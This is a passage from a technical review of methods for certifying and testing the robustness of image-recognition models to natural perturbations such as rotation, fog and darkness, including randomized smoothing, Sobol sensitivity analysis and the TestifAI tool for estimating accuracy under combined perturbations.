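An engineer can avoid most of these mistakes by counting images in three groups, as in this invented example:

| Perturbation | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.2 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
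| Rotation up to 10° | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Rotation looks much harder when measured by the share of images proved safe, but slightly easier when measured by the share of images with a failure found. The true share of images on which some rotation makes the model fail could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, so more computation on the undecided images would be more useful than retraining the model on rotated images.

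*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports results that need this kind of breakdown. It tested a network that judges whether a runway is visible to a landing aircraft. Only 16% of test images passed certification for camera shifts of 10 cm, and only 1% for rotations of 1°. The paper takes this as evidence of limited robustness, which may be right, since the network wasn't trained to be robust. But a 1° rotation doesn't necessarily change the answer on the other 99%, because certification can also fail when the bounds are loose, and the paper notes that larger movements make the bounds harder to fit.

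It also found that certified robustness to a sideways turn of the camera was better when the software filled the edge of the picture with copied image content than when it left a stark border. A certificate covers the perturbation exactly as the formula defines it, including any artificial border that a real camera would never produce.

### Directions taken from the data

Many natural changes can't be described by a formula the way brightness and rotation can, but researchers can instead find directions in the images themselves. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much a collection of images varies along them. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) keeps the leading components that account for 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and discards the rest. Ordinary classifiers proved vulnerable to small attacks confined to the discarded directions.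 The projected classifier is provably immune to these attacks because the projection removes them before classification.

Real images hardly vary in these weak directions, so the directions matter more for attacks than for weather. A direction with low variance can still matter to the task. For example, if a set of two-pixel images varied mostly in brightness, the leading component would be brightness, and keeping only that component would erase the contrast that the classifier needs.

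The other ingredient of this method is randomized smoothing, which replaces the model's answer with a vote. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and p is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the vote, the vote's result can't change within a distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 100 copies and a 0.1% allowance for error, even a unanimous vote supports only p = 0.933, which gives r = 1.5σ. The number of copies therefore limits the certificate however robust the model is.

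*TSS* (2020) designs the smoothing separately for each kind of transformation. For example, varying the brightness at random, instead of adding noise to every pixel, gives a certified range of brightness. This suits a sensitivity profile well, but someone has to choose the transformations in advance.

### Randomized Manifold Smoothing

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, take the directions from similar images instead. Unlike the methods that edit captions, theirs needs no image generator. For an image x, it works as follows:

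1. Find the 500 training images closest to x.
2. Compute their principal directions uⱼ and the variance λⱼ along each.
3. Add random noise to x, with more noise in directions where the neighbours vary more.
4. Take the vote and compute r as before.

The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λⱼ from x in direction uⱼ. The method assumes that images with similar pixel values have similar content, and that the neighbours lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. These assumptions are reasonable for centred portraits but much less so for street scenes, where moving a car sideways changes many pixels. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

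Their main test used a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Certified accuracy is the share of 100 images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate of any size. The three right-hand columns use noise of equal overall strength, less than a sixth that of ordinary noise at the same σ.

| σ | Ordinary noise | All directions, matched strength | Neighbours' directions, equal noise | Neighbours' directions, scaled noise |
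|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

At σ = 1, the main comparison is 86% against 45%. Most of that gain comes from confining the noise to the neighbours' directions. Scaling the noise by their variance adds only four points, or four images.

The 45% under ordinary noise also shows that a large certified range can be misleading. At that noise level the vote is always "no smile", so it never changes and gets the largest possible radius, 1.5. The new method's average radius is 1.16, so ranking the two by radius would favor the classifier whose output doesn't depend on the picture.

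The method also did better on other tasks. At σ = 0.5, when labelling the parts of a face, it certified the correct label for 84% of pixels, compared with 27% for ordinary noise. On ImageNet, with noise added to a list of visual concepts instead of the pixels, the figures were 64% and 0%. Niazi and colleagues report no separate results for fog, brightness or rotation. In their closest test, they trained the smile classifier and chose the neighbours using only photographs that lacked a given attribute. Certified accuracy fell most when the test faces had eyeglasses, high cheekbones or no beard.

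The guarantee is narrower than "robust to natural variation" suggests. Each photograph has 150,528 pixel values, but 500 neighbours span at most 499 directions, and the ellipsoid has zero width in every other direction. Even faint sensor noise would usually take an image outside it. The ellipsoid also doesn't extend far towards other faces. In the units of r, a typical neighbour is at least 22 away, so a radius of 1.16 covers about a twentieth of the distance.

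The proof also keeps the noise fixed at the values computed for x. If a deployed system receives a slightly different image and looks up that image's neighbours, it uses different noise, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the vote, not the original model's single answer.

A more basic problem is that some directions may change the correct answer. Niazi and colleagues list altered smiles among the effects of their noise, and this classifier should respond to those. A large certified region could therefore mean that the classifier overlooks real changes in expression. As with any other perturbation, the tester would have to inspect the directions and remove those that change the correct label.

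### What size of network can these methods handle?

In 2019, Mohapatra and colleagues worked with small networks and images of about 32 × 32 pixels. VeeP later certified AlexNet's robustness to colour and lighting changes on ImageNet photographs. Super-DeepG now certifies robustness to geometric changes on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, without special training.

Certification against camera movement is still at an earlier stage. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses indoor images of 32 × 56 pixels and tiny camera movements. It also gives each pixel its own range of values, which discards the link between pixels that Semantify-NN was designed to keep.

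The benchmarks at the 2026 competition include a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The image encoder DINOv3 is almost fifty times that size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem. Tools earn points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for an undecided case, so a network's inclusion in the benchmarks doesn't mean the tools can certify useful ranges for it.

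Smoothing avoids this limit because it only needs to run the model, whatever its size. Niazi and colleagues needed roughly 20 to 35 seconds per photograph in most of their timing runs, though slow neighbour searches pushed some to about four minutes. With a large encoder, an engineer can therefore certify a vote statistically today, but proving something about the model itself is realistic only for much smaller networks.

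## TestifAI and the effect of combined perturbations

Separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover an image that is both rotated and dark. Sweeps that change one condition at a time leave the same gap, because they include fog by day and clear air at night but not fog at night.

Suppose a model reads road signs with 90% accuracy on clear days, 85% on foggy days, 80% on clear nights and 55% on foggy nights. Fog alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and darkness alone by 10, so adding the two drops would predict 75% on foggy nights. The remaining 20-point drop is the interaction between fog and darkness, which a single-factor sweep doesn't measure.

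### The corners of the cube

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain the objection geometrically in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. The possible values of three inputs form a cube, with normal conditions at its centre. Varying one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and every tested point lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. In a perturbation sweep, the clean image is at a corner, and the tester moves only along the edges that meet there. With three perturbation types at five severities each, this covers 16 of the 216 possible combinations, including the clean image.

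These proportions don't show how much accuracy varies in the untested part. Saltelli and colleagues accept single changes if the model is known to be linear. A sweep with several severities also works when the response to fog is curved, as long as the effects of different perturbation types add up. They can't add up at high severities, because two changes that each lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 40% can't together lower it by 100 points.

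One-at-a-time testing remains popular partly because it is easy to interpret. As Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge, if only one input has changed, any change in the output must come from that input.

### Do combinations do more harm or less?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 driving photographs. They required three vehicle detectors to keep an F1 score of at least 0.65. With one condition at a time, 10 of the 15 pairings of detector and condition met the requirement at every severity. 8 of 27 did with two conditions, and 2 of 21 with three. Some of this decline is automatic. Each two-condition test includes the settings where one condition is absent, so a detector that fails in fog alone also fails the test of fog with rain.

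The TestifAI results for fog combined with low light are more informative. YOLO11s scored highest of the three detectors on clear images, at 0.782, but it was the only one to miss the requirement with fog at half strength and light at its lowest. It scored 0.643 under those conditions, while the others scored 0.663 and 0.667.

Combined perturbations can also do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged the text, pictures and sound given to four models that accept all three, and tested each model in 29 joint conditions. In all but a few cases, accuracy was no lower than under the most harmful component alone. The harshest conditions may look milder than they are, because reviewers had removed pictures and sounds they could no longer interpret. In earlier cases, too, rain added little once an ambulance hid the stop sign,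 and green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

The most severe combination of perturbations doesn't always reduce performance the most. When the images were very noisy, all 14 models in a wider comparison did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely less on text that is obviously corrupted. Testing only the maximum severity of every perturbation could therefore miss the worst failure.

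### Elementary effects

Sensitivity analysis has two standard remedies, both of which Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, set out. The cheaper one, Morris's method of elementary effects, keeps the single changes but repeats them from random starting points. The tester might begin on a rainy night, measure accuracy, then add fog and measure again. If A(s) is the accuracy at a combination of severities s, the elementary effect of type k is

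Eₖ(s) = [ A(s with type k raised by Δ) − A(s) ] / Δ

Two numbers summarise the effects from r starting points:

μ*ₖ = average of |Eₖ|

σₖ = standard deviation of Eₖ

In the invented example, switching a condition on is a step of Δ = 1. Fog lowers the score by 5 points by day and 25 at night, so across both starting points μ* is 15 and σ is 10. Darkness lowers it by 10 points in clear air and 30 in fog, so μ* is 20 and σ is again 10. In the single-factor sweep, the drops were only 5 points for fog and 10 for darkness.

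A large σ shows that the effect depends on the starting point, but it doesn't show why. Fog may interact with darkness, or the step from severity 4 to 5 may have a larger effect than the step from 0 to 1.

For K perturbation types and r starting points, the method needs r(K + 1) evaluations, each of which runs the model on the whole test set at one combination of severities. From each starting point, the tester keeps each change while making the next, so K + 1 evaluations yield K effects. Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 starting points.

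### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. For the sign reader, the division starts from the four accuracies and their averages:

| | Clear | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Night | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Average | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |

If all four conditions are equally common, the variance of accuracy is 181.25 squared points. The average accuracies in clear air and in fog each lie 7.5 points from the overall mean, so fog contributes 7.5² = 56.25, or 31% of the variance. Night contributes 10² = 100 (55%), and the interaction between fog and night contributes the remaining 25 (14%).

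In general, with E for an average and Var for a variance,

Sₖ = Var[ E(A | sₖ) ] / Var(A)

Sⱼₖ = Var[ E(A | sⱼ, sₖ) ] / Var(A) − Sⱼ − Sₖ

Here sₖ is the severity of type k, Sₖ is its own share and Sⱼₖ is the share of its interaction with type j. The total index of a type is its own share plus the shares of all interactions that involve it, which gives 45% for fog and 69% for night. The two totals add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between fog and night.

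The interaction lowers accuracy by 20 points on foggy nights but accounts for only 14% of the variance, because fog's own share is averaged over day and night and already includes part of that loss. Without the interaction, fog would account for only 20% of the variance. An engineer who dismissed the interaction because of its small share would overlook foggy nights, when the model misreads almost half the signs.

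The shares also depend on how often each condition occurs. If fog occurs 5% of the time and night 40%, independently of each other, fog's share falls to 19%, night's share rises to 70%, and their interaction accounts for the other 11%. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that standard Sobol indices require this independence. Real fog often forms at night, so the assumption would be wrong for many roads.

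Estimating the indices by random sampling takes n(K + 2) evaluations, where n is often in the hundreds or thousands. According to *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), a model with 12 inputs needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as the basic Morris method.

### How fast the full grid grows

The table shows the number of evaluations when each perturbation type is either left out or applied at one of five severities. The counts are based on 10 starting points for elementary effects and n = 1,000 for Sobol indices.

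| Types | One at a time | Elementary effects | All singles and pairs | Sobol indices | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 30 | 36 | 4,000 | 36 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 91 | 5,000 | 216 |
| 4 | 21 | 50 | 171 | 6,000 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 26 | 60 | 276 | 7,000 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 51 | 110 | 1,176 | 12,000 | about 60 million |
| 15 | 76 | 160 | 2,701 | 17,000 | about 470 billion |

For up to four perturbation types, a full grid takes less computation than sampling, and the tester can compute the Sobol indices directly from it. A full grid is infeasible for the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

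Order also matters, since blurring a noisy picture differs from adding noise to a blurred one. Counting each order separately increases the grid for three types from 216 combinations to 916. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) combined six corruptions in different orders at fixed severity. There are 1,950 possible sequences of two or more different corruptions, and they tested 160.

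A common way to reduce the number of evaluations is to fit a fast statistical model to a few of them and use it to estimate the rest. Iooss and Lemaître demonstrate this on a formula for the cost of a flood. After they used a Morris analysis to eliminate three of the eight inputs, each full estimate of the Sobol indices took 700,000 runs. A statistical model fitted to just 100 runs gave indices within 17% of the full estimates.

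### How TestifAI estimates untested combinations

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, apply this idea to perturbation testing. They borrow the term tomography from medical scanning, in which a computer reconstructs the inside of a body from many flat X-ray images. Their program, TestifAI, reconstructs accuracy under three or more perturbations from tests with one or two:

1. The tester chooses the perturbation types and their severities, with 0 meaning that a type is absent.
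2. TestifAI runs the model on clean images and under every single perturbation and every pair. For three types, this covers 91 of the 216 combinations.
3. It trains a second model on the results. Each training example consists of the severities and whether the tested model was right about one input.
4. The second model estimates accuracy for the other 125 combinations. The tester can then ask for the average over any region, such as all combinations with zoom above level 2.

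The comparison with scanning is loose because X-rays pass through the inside of the body, while tests with one or two perturbations lie only on the faces of the cube where at least one severity is zero. Estimating the results inside the cube from these faces assumes that the combined effect of three perturbations can be approximated from the effects of pairs.

The simplest such assumption is independence, under which Arif and colleagues multiply the accuracies measured under each perturbation. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the expected accuracy under all three perturbations together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. They propose checking this rule on the pairs of perturbations with a chi-squared test, which compares the gaps between predicted and measured accuracy with those expected by chance.

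If the model also makes mistakes on clean images, the rule wrongly counts those mistakes once for each perturbation. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, it would predict 81% accuracy under two perturbations that have no effect. Dividing by the clean accuracy corrects this. For the foggy night, the corrected rule gives 0.85 × 0.80 / 0.90, or 76%, which is still far above the true 55%.

In their experiments, Arif and colleagues use a random forest, which can learn interactions from the pairs. It averages 100 decision trees, each of which sorts the combinations into groups by severity and predicts each group's average accuracy. Every group contains only measured singles and pairs (or clean images), so the forest cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured. If the lowest measured accuracy is 55%, for fog at night, the forest will predict at least 55% for fog, night and rain together,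 even if the true accuracy is 30%.

### Comparison with exhaustive testing

To check the estimates, Arif and colleagues also ran every combination on five benchmarks with four perturbation types each:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Test examples | Perturbation types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10,000 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.7% | 10,000 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
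| Objects in driving scenes | 82.2% | 1,000 | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| Traffic signs | 97.6% | 12,630 | Darkening, video errors, Gaussian blur, overexposure |
| Pairs of written questions | 91.2% | 1,000 | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation |

The main comparison uses the first three types in each row. Over 90% of the estimates were within 10 points of the true accuracy, but this figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. If all the larger errors were among the 125 untested combinations, up to one in six of those estimates could be off by more than 10 points.

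The paper's headline error of less than 7% is for averages over regions, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. The error reached 10.9 points on one benchmark in the hardest region, which contains the 27 combinations with all three severities at 3 or above. TestifAI had not measured any of these combinations. The paper defines error as predicted minus true accuracy but describes positive errors as pessimistic, although by that formula they are overestimates. If the formula is correct, the forest overestimated accuracy in the most severe conditions, as expected given the lower limit on its predictions.

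Arif and colleagues trained forests on equal numbers of combinations, chosen either at random from the whole grid or in order, with single perturbations first and then pairs. The ordered choice gave lower errors on the remaining combinations, even though more of these involved several perturbations at once. Errors with four types of perturbation were similar to those with three.

The forest did better on driving scenes and written questions than on digits and small photographs, although it had a tenth as many examples per test. Arif and colleagues attribute this to the models' steady responses, and some perturbations may have had little or no effect. A model's accuracy is easy to predict when it hardly changes, so success on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the method can detect dangerous interactions.

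Skipping the 125 combinations reduces the number of model predictions by 58%. For a test set of 10,000 images, that means about 0.9 million predictions instead of 2.16 million. With four perturbation types, 171 of the 1,296 combinations are enough, which reduces the number of predictions by 87%.

TestifAI can also stop a test early when successive batches of 100 inputs give nearly the same accuracy. Stopping early raised the saving with three perturbation types to between 62% and 83% on four benchmarks, but made no difference on the written questions. The published rule requires batch accuracies to differ by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy on 100 inputs is always a whole percentage, so the batches must match exactly, which depends partly on chance.

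### When pairs give no warning

Suppose a model can recognise a stop sign by its colour, its outline or its lettering. Darkness removes the colour, snow on the edges hides the outline, and blur erases the lettering. Accuracy stays at 90% under any two of these perturbations because one clue remains, but the model fails under all three. TestifAI would still predict 90%, because no perturbation lowers accuracy alone or in a pair. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when three perturbations interact in a way that pairs don't reveal. They recommend measuring some combinations of three, which improved their estimates for four types of perturbation.

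Combining perturbations also makes it harder to keep the correct label. A sign that is readable in fog or with motion blur may be unreadable with both. Arif and colleagues use the kernel inception distance, which compares the statistics of altered and original images, to flag unrealistic combinations. But people could identify only some of the images that had the same score, so a person still has to look at samples.

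### Choosing between a single-factor sweep and combinations

A single-factor sweep can be enough to reject a model. If light fog alone lowers accuracy below the requirement, the engineer doesn't need to test fog at night before ruling out driving in fog. A sweep is also suitable for comparing fixes for one known fault, such as a crooked camera mount, and for testing conditions that don't occur together.

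A first screening that varies one perturbation at a time needs only 76 evaluations to show which of 15 types do the most harm. Dropping the types that seem harmless is riskier, because a perturbation that has no effect on a clear day may matter at night. Computing elementary effects from 10 starting points would take 160 evaluations and give some protection against dropping a type that matters.

A claim that a car can drive safely in fog and at night also covers foggy nights, so the evidence has to include them. Li and colleagues' method, ALONSO, is designed to find which combinations pass without testing every one. It fits a smooth surface to the scores measured so far and estimates how uncertain that surface is at each untested setting. It then tests the setting that should give the most information about which others pass.

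On grids of 729 settings, each combining three conditions, ALONSO stopped after an average of 69 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged no more than 5% of the settings that failed and no more than 5% of those that passed. In the other two, it missed one failing setting out of six or thirteen, so it can still miss a small dangerous region. The weather was simulated, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the limits hold in real weather on a new route.

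The tester can check the estimates, whichever method supplies them, by measuring a random sample of the remaining combinations. If all 60 combinations in a sample meet the requirement, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the remaining combinations fail. With four types of perturbation and 1,125 untested combinations, up to 56 could still fail, so combinations that are common on the car's routes or especially dangerous need their own tests.
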